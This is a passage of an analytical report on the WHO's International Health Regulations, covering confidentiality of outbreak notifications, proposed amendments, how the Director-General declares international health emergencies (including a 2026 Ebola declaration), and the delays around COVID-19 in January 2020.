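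The WHO keeps its internal risk assessments confidential. They include its own opinion of whether the country can control the outbreak, so WHO staff already gather the kind of evidence that the condition on capacity requires. The WHO may share a finished assessment with the country. If it rates the overall risk as high or very high, it also informs the UN secretariat.

In an average month, according to Hamblion, the WHO scans about 60,000 pieces of information, which yield around 1,000 relevant signals and 35 new events. It posts ten notices on the restricted site for governments and publishes five in Disease Outbreak News. Most new events lead to neither kind of notice. The figures don't show how many of these the WHO held back because of Article 11. Many were probably too small or too local for other countries to need to know about them.

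During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO listed possible reforms. One was for states to communicate more proactively through the site. Another was to publish regular reports on how well each country met its duty to share information, "without naming and blaming".

### An invented outbreak, day by day

The pneumonia cluster in the hypothetical port city shows how these rules work together. Six patients and two nurses are ill, the cause is unknown, and the health ministry has decided it must notify the WHO.

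| Day | What happens | What other governments know | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ministry notifies the WHO of eight cases. | Nothing | Nothing beyond hospital gossip |
| 3 | The WHO asks whether it may inform other governments. The ministry refuses. | Nothing | No change |
| 6 | A neighbouring country finds a similar illness in a traveller from the port and reports it to the WHO. | The neighbour knows about its own patient. | No change |
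| 8 | Laboratory results match, and the WHO confirms international spread. It sends the ministry a draft notice. | No change | No change |
| 9 | The ministry corrects one case number and objects to the notice. The WHO posts it on the Event Information Site. | All of them have the facts, the risk assessment and the WHO's advice, in confidence. | No change |
| 12 | A local newspaper reports that a mystery illness has killed twenty people. Nobody has died. | No change | A false story |
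| 14 | After consulting the ministry, the WHO publishes a notice in Disease Outbreak News. | No change | The WHO's account |

The ministry's refusal on day 3 is effective only if no release condition holds, and the WHO could argue that one already does. The city is a busy port, so infected people may be leaving every day. The nurses' illness suggests that the disease passes between people, and nobody has a test for it. Here the WHO is cautious and waits for firmer evidence, but a bolder WHO might have informed other governments on day 3. The text permits either choice, so the six-day delay results from both the ministry's refusal and the WHO's judgement.

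The neighbour's report on day 6 gets the same protection as the ministry's notification. But Article 11 restricts the WHO, not the governments that report to it, so the neighbour can still announce its own patient or call other focal points.

By day 9 the ministry has objected, and the WHO can proceed without its agreement. Other governments can now alert their hospitals and watch for travellers from the port. They can also close their borders, since Article 11 requires them to keep the information confidential but does not otherwise control how they use it.

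The false newspaper story allows the WHO to inform the public. Without it, no information about the outbreak would have been public, and the WHO could not have published the details in the ministry's notification. If the story had appeared on day 2, the WHO could have passed the newspaper's claims to other governments after consulting the ministry and trying to verify them, but it would have needed the ministry's agreement or a release condition to give them the ministry's correct figures.

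### Whether confidentiality brings warnings forward or delays them

Defenders of these rules argue that countries would otherwise delay reports for fear of losing trade and travel. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, by Berman and Sharma (2024), cites the recent example of South Africa, which suffered economic and reputational damage after it detected the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Confidentiality also spares countries from bans over the many false alarms that Annex 2 produces.

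No study described so far has measured whether the promise of confidentiality brings earlier reports. The promise can influence an undecided ministry, but it does little to change the mind of one that has already chosen to hide an outbreak. It also expires at an inconvenient time for the affected country. As soon as a release condition holds, the WHO uses the Event Information Site to inform other governments, which are the ones that impose travel bans, whether or not the public knows about the outbreak.

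Critics say the rules give the affected government too many opportunities to slow the warning. It can refuse to agree to early release or spend time disputing a draft notice. It also controls much of the evidence the WHO would need to show that a release condition holds. For instance, a ministry that was slow to trace patients' contacts would also be slow to find contacts who had gone abroad.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, proposed a bigger change in its May 2021 report. According to Berman and Sharma, it recommended that the WHO have authority to publish information about health risks without prior approval from national governments. A separate committee that examined how the IHR worked during the pandemic also called early alert a major area of failure. It asked for changes that would let the WHO use "its full powers"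 under the existing rules.

If the text of the International Health Regulations is the main obstacle to releasing information, governments need to amend it. But if the WHO has been too cautious with the powers it already has, an amendment may change little, because officials who hesitate to use the current release conditions might also hesitate to use new ones.

Article 11 gives some support to both views. The WHO can already inform governments over an objection when it has evidence that controls will fail or that the country cannot cope, so it does not always need prior approval. But when none of the conditions holds, the text prevents it from sharing a notification without consent. The text also limits public release by requiring that other information already be public, a requirement the WHO cannot meet by being bolder.

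### Proposals to reduce the affected government's influence

In January 2022 the United States proposed amendments that would have settled much of this argument in the critics' favour. Health Policy Watch's *United States Fast Tracks World Health Assembly Proposal* (2022) reported that the aim was approval at the Assembly only three months later, after a series of closely spaced informal negotiations. The proposal, circulated by WHO (2022), covered thirteen articles. The changes that bear most directly on consultation and release were these:

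| Subject | United States proposal | Text adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial reports (Article 9) | The WHO could act without first consulting the government or trying to verify the report. | The WHO must still consult and try to verify first. |
| Offers of help (Article 10) | If a government did not accept within 48 hours, the WHO would have to share what it knew, provided the risk justified it. | The WHO should share what it knows when the risk justifies it. There is no deadline. |
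| Release conditions (Article 11) | The WHO could also release information whenever it decided that other governments needed it to assess their risk. | There is no new condition. |
| The affected government (Article 11) | The WHO would inform it of a planned release. | The WHO must still consult it. |
| The public (Article 11) | The WHO would have to publish when the two tests were satisfied. | The WHO may publish when they are. |

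The extra release condition would have made the greatest difference. The existing conditions all depend on facts about the outbreak or on a declared PHEIC, while this one required only that the WHO think others needed to know. Almost any notification of an unexplained disease would have satisfied it, so the WHO could have ended confidentiality whenever it chose. In the invented outbreak, other governments could have read about the first eight cases on day 3.

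The United States also wanted to reword the restriction on notified information so that it required release once a condition was met, rather than forbidding release until then. This change alone would have done less than it appears to, because the first paragraph of Article 11 already requires the WHO to inform governments once the restriction lifts. Finally, the proposal called for an annual report to the Assembly on how the WHO used Article 11, including each time it shared information that the affected government had not verified. The report would have let governments check whether the WHO was using its new freedom carelessly.

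The Assembly did not adopt these changes in 2022 but invited proposals from all countries. WHO's *Proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) lists fifteen submissions, several on behalf of whole regions. The European Union's members wanted the Event Information Site to become a secure platform where governments could exchange information with each other and the WHO. Their version of Article 11 kept the words "in confidence", but they also proposed that the WHO make notified information available to all States Parties to support research, under arrangements the Assembly would work out later.

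Some countries wanted tighter secrecy. One proposal, listed without its sponsors' names in the WHO's *Reference document* (2023), would have stopped the WHO from passing notified information to anyone directly or indirectly involved in conflict. The Review Committee, a group of experts who gave technical advice on the proposed amendments, objected that the IHR are meant to apply universally and that the WHO cannot exclude some member countries from the information it sends out.

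The Review Committee was also wary of the changes to Article 9. If the WHO stopped consulting governments about unofficial reports, it might receive less information from them and might be unable to establish the facts without their help. It would also be more exposed to false reports. As a compromise, the committee suggested deleting only the words that require consultation "before taking any action", which would have let the WHO consult the government while responding to an urgent report. The committee also noted that the WHO had no duty to take reasonable steps to protect its sources, and that none of the proposals addressed this.

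The committee was harsher about Article 10. It thought limits of 24 and 48 hours were probably unrealistic, because a government might need several levels of approval before accepting an offer of help. Existing response times support this concern. Hamblion reports that 66% of replies to verification requests in 2022 arrived in 24 to 48 hours, and accepting a foreign team is a bigger decision than answering a question. The committee also opposed dropping the requirement to consider the affected government's views, because the WHO could lose that government's long-term trust in exchange for any gain in speed. It said that many of the amendments, taken together, would make the article "punitive in nature rather than genuinely collaborative".

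The committee responded much more favourably to the Article 11 proposals. It recognised that they would make sharing the default and that replacing "consult" with "inform" would strengthen this effect, but it found them generally consistent with the article's purpose. It objected mainly to details, saying for example that reporting to the Assembly on every use of the article would be too much work, and that the text should not name the Event Information Site because the WHO might replace it. It described greater openness, including towards the public, as an important goal.

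Governments nevertheless left Article 11 almost unchanged. In 2024 they added only that a PHEIC includes a pandemic emergency, which creates no new ground for release. The committee's compromise on Article 9 also failed. The only clear move towards earlier sharing was the change from "may" to "should" in Article 10.

Expert objections cannot fully explain the result, because governments also refused changes that the experts had broadly welcomed. Many governments may have preferred to keep some influence over the announcement, since any of them might one day have an outbreak. Berman and Sharma found that the mechanisms in the final amendments were mostly "soft, consultative, or voluntary", and weaker than those in a draft negotiators had considered shortly before.

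## Who declares an international emergency and on what test

Only the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A declaration warns the public, and under Article 11 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) it also allows the WHO to share with other governments what the affected country reported in confidence. The IHR define a PHEIC in one sentence and set out a procedure for deciding whether an event is one. Both the definition and the procedure leave the Director-General a lot of discretion, which successive Directors-General have used differently in the nine declarations since 2009.

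### The definition of a PHEIC

Under Article 1, an event is a PHEIC only if it is extraordinary, poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response.

The IHR do not define what makes an event extraordinary. A new virus could qualify, and so could a familiar one that appears in an unexpected place or has no vaccine.

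The second part requires only a risk of international spread, so the Director-General can declare a PHEIC before any other country has a case. As with notification, the cause does not have to be an infection, although all nine declarations so far have concerned viruses.

The third part includes the word "potentially", so nobody has to prove that an international response is already necessary.

The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, and no minimum severity for the disease. In 2026 the Director-General declared a PHEIC over an Ebola outbreak with ten confirmed cases. In June 2019 the WHO had still not declared one over an earlier Ebola outbreak that had killed more than 1,300 people.

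This test is separate from the one governments use to decide whether to notify the WHO. A ministry must notify if it answers yes to two of the four questions in Annex 2, while a PHEIC requires all three parts of the definition. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (2026), an article on African health security, confuses the two tests when it says that states must notify the WHO if an event meets two parts of the PHEIC definition. Most notified events never become a PHEIC, and no disease becomes one automatically. A government must always notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, but the case would become a PHEIC only if the Director-General decided that it was one.

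### Article 12: with and without the government's agreement

Article 12 tells the Director-General to decide on the basis of the information received, particularly from the country where the event is happening. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Director-General assesses the event and forms a preliminary view that it is a PHEIC.
2. The Director-General consults the affected government about that view.
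3. If they agree, the Director-General can declare the PHEIC, and asks the Emergency Committee for its views on suitable temporary recommendations.
4. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General asks the committee whether the event is a PHEIC, and then makes the final decision.

The affected government therefore has no veto. The 48-hour limit stops it from prolonging the argument but doesn't make the WHO act sooner, because the period begins only after the Director-General has formed a preliminary view and raised it with the government. Article 12 sets no deadline for either step.

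The International Health Regulations require the Director-General to ask the committee whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) only when the Director-General and the government disagree. Many accounts describe the committee's advice as necessary before every declaration. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*, for example, says that the Director-General has to declare a PHEIC after the committee recommends it. This was a fair description of practice until 2026, because Directors-General always asked the committee.

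One paragraph of Article 12 complicates this reading. It lists what the Director-General must consider in every case: information from the affected state, the Annex 2 flowchart, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with international traffic. The better view seems to be that the Director-General must consider the committee's advice only if there is any, since the paragraph on agreement would otherwise serve little purpose. The WHO adopted this view in 2026. A critic could still argue that the Director-General must wait for the committee, because nobody can consider advice it has not yet given.

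An international AI body that copied this procedure could act fastest when the government hosting the AI developer agreed with it. If that government objected, the body would have to wait two days and then convene its experts.

### The Emergency Committee

The Director-General assembles a new Emergency Committee for each event from a roster of experts that the WHO keeps under the IHR, and can add people from the WHO's other advisory panels. According to slides by WHO (2023), the committee also includes an expert nominated by the affected state, and the WHO checks members for conflicts of interest before each meeting. Jee (2020), a member of the COVID-19 committee, reports in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that it had 15 members.

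The committee advises on whether an event is a PHEIC, what to recommend, and when the emergency is over. The affected state can influence the decision when the Director-General consults it, when it nominates an expert, and when it presents information at the committee's invitation. Countries that fear importing the disease have no equivalent rights.

The committee can meet quickly. WHO staff recalled in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* that the first committee met by teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. But the committee cannot convene itself, so its experts have no formal way to advise on whether an event is an international emergency unless the Director-General asks them.

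### What a declaration does

The main legal consequence of a PHEIC is that the Director-General issues temporary recommendations. These are advice to governments on matters such as disease surveillance, treatment, border screening and travel. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them (ASIL Insights, 2024). When an acute emergency becomes a longer-term problem, the Director-General can issue standing recommendations instead, as happened with COVID-19 and mpox.

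Governments do not have to follow the WHO's recommendations. Declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) doesn't allow the WHO to close or reopen borders, or to punish a government that ignores its advice. Governments may also take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, subject to some conditions in the International Health Regulations (IHR).

The temporary recommendations for Ebola in May 2026 are a typical example. In its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), WHO divided countries into those with cases, those sharing a land border with them, and all others. It advised the two affected countries to screen departing travellers and to stop infected people and their contacts from travelling abroad, except for medical evacuation. It advised their neighbours to investigate any suspected case within 24 hours. It did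 not recommend that other countries suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers. WHO asked all countries to report every three months on how they were following the advice, but could not compel them to do so.

The declaration still matters because governments, donors and journalists pay attention to it. This can bring help to the affected country, but also travel bans and lost trade. The Director-General and the committee know this, and arguments over particular declarations have often been about the likely reaction as well as the disease.

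### Every declaration since 2009

The table gives the figures known at about the time of each declaration. They aren't strictly comparable, because early counts mix suspected and confirmed cases in different ways.

| Date | Event | Known at the time | Committee's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | Cases in three countries | In favour |
| 5 May 2014 | Polio | Small numbers of cases in countries including Afghanistan, Pakistan and Nigeria, with some international spread | In favour |
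| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths | Unanimously in favour |
| 1 February 2016 | Clusters of birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika | Clusters in the Americas, with the link to Zika still unproven | In favour |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | About 2,500 cases and nearly 1,700 deaths | In favour, after advising against three times |
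| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries | In favour, a week after its first meeting ended without a declaration |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | 17,186 cases in 75 countries and 77 deaths | Six in favour, nine against |
| 14 August 2024 | Mpox (new variant) | More than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths in the year so far | In favour |
| 17 May 2026 | Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus | 10 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths | Had not met. Agreed two days later |

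Committees also met on MERS, yellow fever in 2016, and an earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC in 2018, but none of those led to a PHEIC. The polio declaration has never ended, so the world has been in at least one formal health emergency since May 2014.

### Swine flu in 2009

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first PHEIC on 25 April 2009, the same day she convened the committee. According to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat and Amri, 2025), a study of committee statements, the committee supported the declaration even though it said it needed more information about how the virus was spreading. That day, the WHO still had influenza at phase 3 on a separate scale of pandemic phases, which it has since abandoned. Phase 3 did not assume sustained spread between people.

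Critics later accused the WHO of frightening the public over a fairly mild disease. They focused mainly on its June announcement of a pandemic, after which governments bought large amounts of vaccine. A WHO-sponsored study published in 2013 estimated that the virus had killed about as many people as seasonal influenza does. But its victims were younger, so they lost more years of life.

The charge of overreaction relies partly on hindsight. In April nobody knew how deadly the virus would be, and waiting to find out would have defeated the purpose of an early warning. The PHEIC definition also has no threshold for severity, so a new influenza virus that crosses borders can meet all three parts even if most patients recover at home. A critic who thinks a mild disease should not count is objecting to the definition itself.

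The complaint about the committee's membership was stronger. The WHO withheld the members' names while the committee was at work, saying secrecy would protect them from outside influence, so outsiders could not check whether an adviser had ties to companies that sold vaccines or antiviral drugs. This made it hard for the WHO to answer accusations of bias, whether or not they were true. The WHO now publishes the names.

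### West African Ebola in 2014

In 2014 the WHO faced the opposite criticism, that it had declared an emergency too late. A laboratory identified Ebola in Guinea in March, health authorities then confirmed cases in Liberia, and by May the disease had reached Sierra Leone. By then the outbreak was deadly, unusual for the region and international, but Chan did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, more than four months after the first laboratory result.

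Internal emails and memos, which the Associated Press obtained and reported in 2015, help explain the delay. In June 2014, WHO officials discussing a declaration worried that it might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. One senior official described a declaration as a last resort.

The WHO caused this delay by taking months to consult the committee, which unanimously agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC at its first meeting on 6 August. Studies of committee statements cannot detect this kind of delay, because the committee issues no statement until it meets.

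The officials had some reason to worry, because Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were poor countries that needed foreign doctors and supplies, and a frightened reaction abroad could have cut them off. But Article 12 does not list the affected government's anger among the things the Director-General must consider. It does list interference with international traffic, which arguably covers some of the economic harm, but the Director-General could have discussed that risk openly with the committee in June.

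### Three refusals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The next large Ebola outbreak began in the eastern DRC in August 2018. By then Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus was Director-General. He convened the committee in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. Each time it advised against a PHEIC and he accepted the advice.

When committees had previously declined to support a PHEIC, they said that the conditions for one were not met. In October 2018 the committee said instead that a PHEIC should not be declared "at this time", and in April 2019 it said that declaring one would bring no added benefit.

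The June decision was harder to explain. A five-year-old boy and his grandmother had just died of Ebola in Uganda, the outbreak's first deaths outside the DRC. According to Hemmat and Amri, the committee accepted that the Ugandan cases amounted to international spread and that the risk of further spread in the region was very high. It still advised against a declaration. Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, told reporters that there was "nothing to gain" from a PHEIC but "potentially a lot to lose".

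There is a reasonable case for this view. International agencies were already helping, and health workers were using an experimental vaccine. If other countries responded to a declaration by closing their borders, they could damage the DRC's economy and make it harder to get staff and supplies to the outbreak. A committee that expected a declaration to do this harm and bring no extra help might sensibly prefer to wait.

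Under the IHR, however, whether an event is a PHEIC is a separate question from what declaring one would achieve. If a committee mixes the two, other governments may take a refusal to mean that the danger is limited, when the experts actually think the danger is great but the label unhelpful. The committee's prediction was also open to dispute. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical charity Wellcome, thought declaring a PHEIC would have been justified and would have brought more political support and money.

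On 14 July, officials confirmed a case in Goma, a large Congolese city with an international airport. The committee met again three days later and supported declaring a PHEIC. It gave the Goma case as its main reason. Members also said the rest of the world was not paying enough attention to the outbreak.

The case in Goma increased the risk of spread because so many people travel through the city. But Goma is inside the DRC, and the disease had already crossed a border in June. The committee's view of publicity changed more strikingly than the facts did. In June it saw nothing to gain from a declaration, and a month later it hoped one would make other countries do more, though the definition mentions neither consideration.

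### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, had long circulated in parts of Africa before it began to spread in 2022 in many countries where it had been rare. The committee first met on 23 June, when there were more than 2,100 cases in over 42 countries, and advised against declaring a PHEIC. A month later there were about eight times as many cases.

The committee met again on 21 July but could not agree, with nine members against a PHEIC and six in favour. Two days later, Tedros declared a PHEIC, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

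He could do this because the committee only advises. The members also had good reasons to disagree. The disease had spread unusually widely and scientists did not fully understand why, which favoured a declaration, but it had caused only five deaths outside Africa. The IHR give no rule for weighing wide spread against low severity, so two experts with the same data could honestly reach different answers.

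The WHO published both sets of views in the committee's statement, so readers could see what the experts had disagreed about and that the Director-General had made the decision himself. Under Article 12, the decision had always been his, but in 2022 he had to defend the declaration as his own judgement because he could not point to the committee's advice as he had been able to in 2019.

Of the 77 deaths reported by then, 72 were in Africa. WHO declared the PHEIC when the disease was spreading across Europe and the Americas, after decades in which it had killed people in African countries without one. One could defend this because the definition concerns unusual events and risks to other states, and a long-standing local disease may be neither. But it also makes a PHEIC a poor indicator of where a disease does the most harm.

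### Bundibugyo Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. He did so before convening an Emergency Committee, which he told the World Health Assembly no Director-General had done before, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. The official statement is dated 17 May, but a later WHO outbreak notice gives 16 May, and the allAfrica report quotes Tedros as saying 18 May.

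According to that outbreak notice (WHO, 2026), the person presumed to be the first case fell ill on 25 April, probably in Mongbwalu, a busy mining area in Ituri province in the eastern DRC. Laboratory tests confirmed the virus on 14 May. WHO calls this a four-week gap in detection, although the dates are only 19 days apart. It suggests that health workers did not suspect Ebola at first because other illnesses with similar symptoms were circulating. Four health workers at Mongbwalu's hospital died within four days.

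The DRC announced the outbreak on 15 May, and on the same day Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller from the DRC. WHO declared an international emergency about three days after the laboratory result. The same step had taken more than four months in West Africa and almost a year in the 2018 outbreak.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) sets out how Tedros applied each part of the definition:

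- **Extraordinary event.** Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more people were infected than anyone had counted. Armed conflict and constant movement of people made the outbreak harder to control, and there was no approved vaccine.
- **Risk to other states.** Two people who had travelled from the DRC were in intensive care in Kampala, Uganda's capital, and one had died. They had no apparent link to each other.
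- **Coordinated response.** The affected countries needed international help to find out how large the outbreak was, and to improve surveillance and control.

This explanation is much fuller than those the early committees gave. It also gives uncertainty as a reason to act, as the Zika committee did in 2016 when it cited gaps in knowledge.

The Director-General acted under the second paragraph of Article 12, which covers agreement between him and the affected government. The statement says that he consulted the DRC and Uganda, and it includes thanks to their leaders for their frankness about the risk to other countries. It doesn't explicitly say that they agreed, but the use of that paragraph implies they did. If either had objected, he would probably have had to wait up to 48 hours and then ask the committee.

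Because the committee had not met, the statement contained "WHO advice" instead of temporary recommendations. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and the formal recommendations followed on 22 May. Tedros gained about two days by not waiting. The earlier delays had lasted months, mainly because the WHO was slow to convene a committee or the committee advised against a PHEIC. A faster meeting would not have prevented them. The Director-General's willingness to decide on very early evidence was the more important change in 2026.

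Moving quickly also led to a small error. The first version of the statement reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, but a second test was negative and the WHO corrected the text the same day. The error did not affect the case for a declaration, but it shows why a body that decides within days needs a way to correct itself in public.

The outbreak grew quickly, and by 21 May there were 85 confirmed cases in the two countries and 746 suspected cases in the DRC. The committee met for the second time on 18 August, and WHO reported that Tedros accepted its advice to continue the PHEIC. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), the committee praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, but called the epidemic's growth in the DRC a matter of "grave concern".

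By mid-November the outbreak had caused more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths, according to a joint statement by international agencies published in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The disease had reached 67 health zones in eight Congolese provinces, and travellers had recently carried it to Kenya and Nigeria. Health workers had brought most of the early centres under control, but the DRC was still reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week. Later that month, after another committee meeting, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research.

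The early declaration did not contain the outbreak. It may have kept the outbreak smaller, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The same declaration covered Uganda and the DRC from the same day, but only Uganda stopped transmission. The agencies blamed the DRC's difficulties on conflict and displacement. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres, which meant that health workers were finding patients too late, and many of those workers were being paid late. A PHEIC can draw attention to such problems, but it does not give the WHO the power to solve them.

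### Whether committees apply the test consistently

Mullen and colleagues examined 66 published statements, from swine flu in 2009 to the first months of COVID-19, and found that the committees often failed to explain which parts of the legal definition of an international emergency an event had met. Worsnop and colleagues examined temporary recommendations issued up to April 2023 and found that the advice on travel and trade was often hard to interpret or to connect with what the IHR require.

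Hemmat and Amri extended this work to 101 statements issued between April 2009 and November 2023. The statements came from ten committees, seven of which led to a PHEIC. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the reasons given, and found several inconsistencies:

- **Spread between people.** The committee on MERS cited the lack of established human-to-human transmission as a reason not to support a PHEIC. In 2009 the swine flu committee had supported one when the WHO's own pandemic scale had not yet recognised sustained transmission of that kind.
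- **Missing information.** Gaps in knowledge did not prevent the swine flu declaration, and they were a stated reason for the one on Zika.
- **The word "extraordinary".** The swine flu committee did not use it when supporting the PHEIC, but later justified ending the emergency by saying that the event was no longer extraordinary. In the DRC, the committee called the outbreak extraordinary and still advised against a declaration.

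Some of this variation is to be expected, because MERS, Zika and Ebola spread in different ways and a fact that matters for one may not matter for another. MERS outbreaks also occurred largely in hospitals, which gave the committee another reason to think MERS could be controlled. The DRC case is the most convincing example of inconsistency, because it involves one committee and one outbreak, and the committee itself said the event was extraordinary and had spread abroad.

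The method has limits too. One researcher coded all the statements by hand, and others might have grouped the reasons differently. More importantly, officials prepare these short statements for publication, so a committee may have carefully discussed all three parts of the definition and then mentioned only one. The studies therefore show more about how well committees explain their advice than about how they reach it. The explanation matters a great deal to governments and the public, who usually have nothing else to rely on.

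Hemmat and Amri also found that committees have explained their use of the definition more often since COVID-19, and that their statements have become longer and more clearly organised. Some COVID-19 statements still mentioned only part of the test. The 2026 declaration, which falls outside their study, continues the trend by addressing each part of the test under its own heading.

In a 2018 article on what determines the timing of a declaration, Hoffman and Silverberg compared the responses to swine flu, West African Ebola and Zika. They found that more severe outbreaks did not get faster declarations, and suggested that the international response sped up when Americans were infected. Their suggestion is plausible, but three outbreaks are too few to separate the effect of American cases from the effects of other differences between the outbreaks.

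Hemmat and Amri recommend that the WHO adopt a standard interpretation of the three parts of the definition. The World Health Assembly moved in this direction in June 2024, when it asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for deciding on PHEICs and to review it regularly with member states. A shared method would make it easier to see when a committee had departed from the test, but it would also give governments another opportunity to argue for a higher threshold. The Assembly's request does not require the Director-General to explain each decision in terms of the method.

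## The delays of January 2020

The WHO first heard of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019 and declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 30 January 2020. Critics have blamed China, the WHO and other governments for delays in the response, and there is evidence against each of the three. Chinese officials kept information from the public and from one another, and they gave the WHO fewer details than it needed. The WHO was cautious in describing the danger. After the declaration, most governments did little until March.

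The fullest account is *COVID-19* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which read the WHO's internal documents and correspondence and interviewed people involved in China and elsewhere. Sudhvir Singh, Alexandra Phelan and colleagues later compared the Panel's chronology with the duties in the International Health Regulations (IHR) in the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to the Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021), they included many members of the Panel's secretariat, so their article is not an independent check on its facts.

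### What the WHO knew and whom it told

The table combines the Panel's chronology with WHO's own timeline and the statements it issued at the time.

| Date | What the WHO knew | What it told governments | What it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan had 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, according to the city. | No general alert | Nothing |
| 3 January | Chinese officials reported 44 cases. | No general alert | Nothing |
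| 4 January | No change | No general alert | A tweet about a cluster of cases with no deaths |
| 5 January | No change | A notice on the Event Information Site, with advice on precautions against respiratory infections | The first Disease Outbreak News notice |
| 9–13 January | The cause was a new coronavirus. Scientists had published its genome, and Thailand had a case. | Guidance on how to respond, and instructions for a laboratory test | The same documents, and a notice reporting no clear evidence of spread between people |
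| 19–21 January | The virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. | The same tweet as the public | A tweet about limited spread between people |
| 22–23 January | China had 557 confirmed cases, and travellers had carried the virus abroad. | No PHEIC, and a divided committee | The same announcement |
| 30 January | China had 7,711 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had cases too. | A PHEIC, with temporary recommendations | The same announcement |

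The WHO told the public about the cluster a day before it sent governments a formal notice, although under Article 11 governments normally hear first. The city of Wuhan had already published its own bulletin, so there was little left to keep confidential. Article 11 lets the WHO release information once a disease has crossed a border, so after Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January, the WHO could have shared whatever China reported.

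The Panel blamed the slow pace on the IHR, including their step-by-step rules on confidentiality and verification. Its chronology only partly supports this. Verification took up some of the first few days, but for most of January the WHO lacked information rather than permission to release it.

### How the WHO found out

On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to the city's hospitals about pneumonia linked to the Huanan seafood market. The commission demanded secrecy, according to a chronology from Oxford University Press (2024), but internet users leaked the notices within minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. The Chinese business press had reported the story by the next morning.

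The WHO then heard of the outbreak in three ways on the same day. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the press reports and emailed the WHO through the IHR reporting system to ask for more information. Someone posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story on ProMED, where the WHO's monitoring system picked it up. In the afternoon, Wuhan's health commission published its bulletin, and the WHO's office in China noticed it.

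Unofficial reporting worked well here, because the WHO learned of the outbreak about a day after the hospitals received the notices. But the first two routes both depended on the leak, and the third on the city's decision to publish, so the system had less backup than three independent routes would have provided.

The WHO's public statements were unclear about how it had learned of the outbreak. Its tweet of 4 January said that China had reported the cluster to it, and its notice the next day said only that its China office "was informed". *From outbreak to pandemic*, a news report on the timeline that the WHO published while under criticism from the United States, still said that China had reported the cluster on 31 December. China was credited with this report, which it had apparently not made, until April, when Michael Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, explained that WHO headquarters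 had learned of the outbreak from ProMED.

### The delay within China

Doctors in Wuhan quickly saw that something was wrong. On 24 December 2019 they sent a private laboratory a sample from a patient who was not responding to treatment. The Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reports that by 27 December the company Vision Medicals had assembled most of the genome of a virus resembling SARS. The company alerted Wuhan officials, who issued their notices three days later.

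George Gao, the head of China's national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak from social media late on 30 December, according to Oxford University Press. The IHR require local officials to report urgent events upwards immediately. Gao instead seems to have found out much as the WHO did, through people who ignored an instruction to keep quiet.

National experts were in Wuhan the next day, a much faster response than during SARS, when Guangdong took twelve weeks to inform Beijing. But the city was also punishing people who talked about the outbreak. Ai Fen, a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, had shared a photograph of a laboratory report showing a positive result for SARS. Her colleague Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, sent it to a group of former classmates. On 1 January, Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they reprimanded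 Li. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February.

The outbreak was secret for only about a day. Officials took three more weeks to confirm that the virus was spreading between people, although there were signs of this by the end of December. The Panel describes a woman who had been to the seafood market and whose husband and son had similar chest scans, though neither had been there. Later studies linked only 55–66% of the early confirmed cases to the market.

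Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had decoded the genome by 5 January, and Zhang warned the National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, that the virus was "likely infectious". The national disease control centre raised its emergency level to the second highest but had no authority to alert the public.

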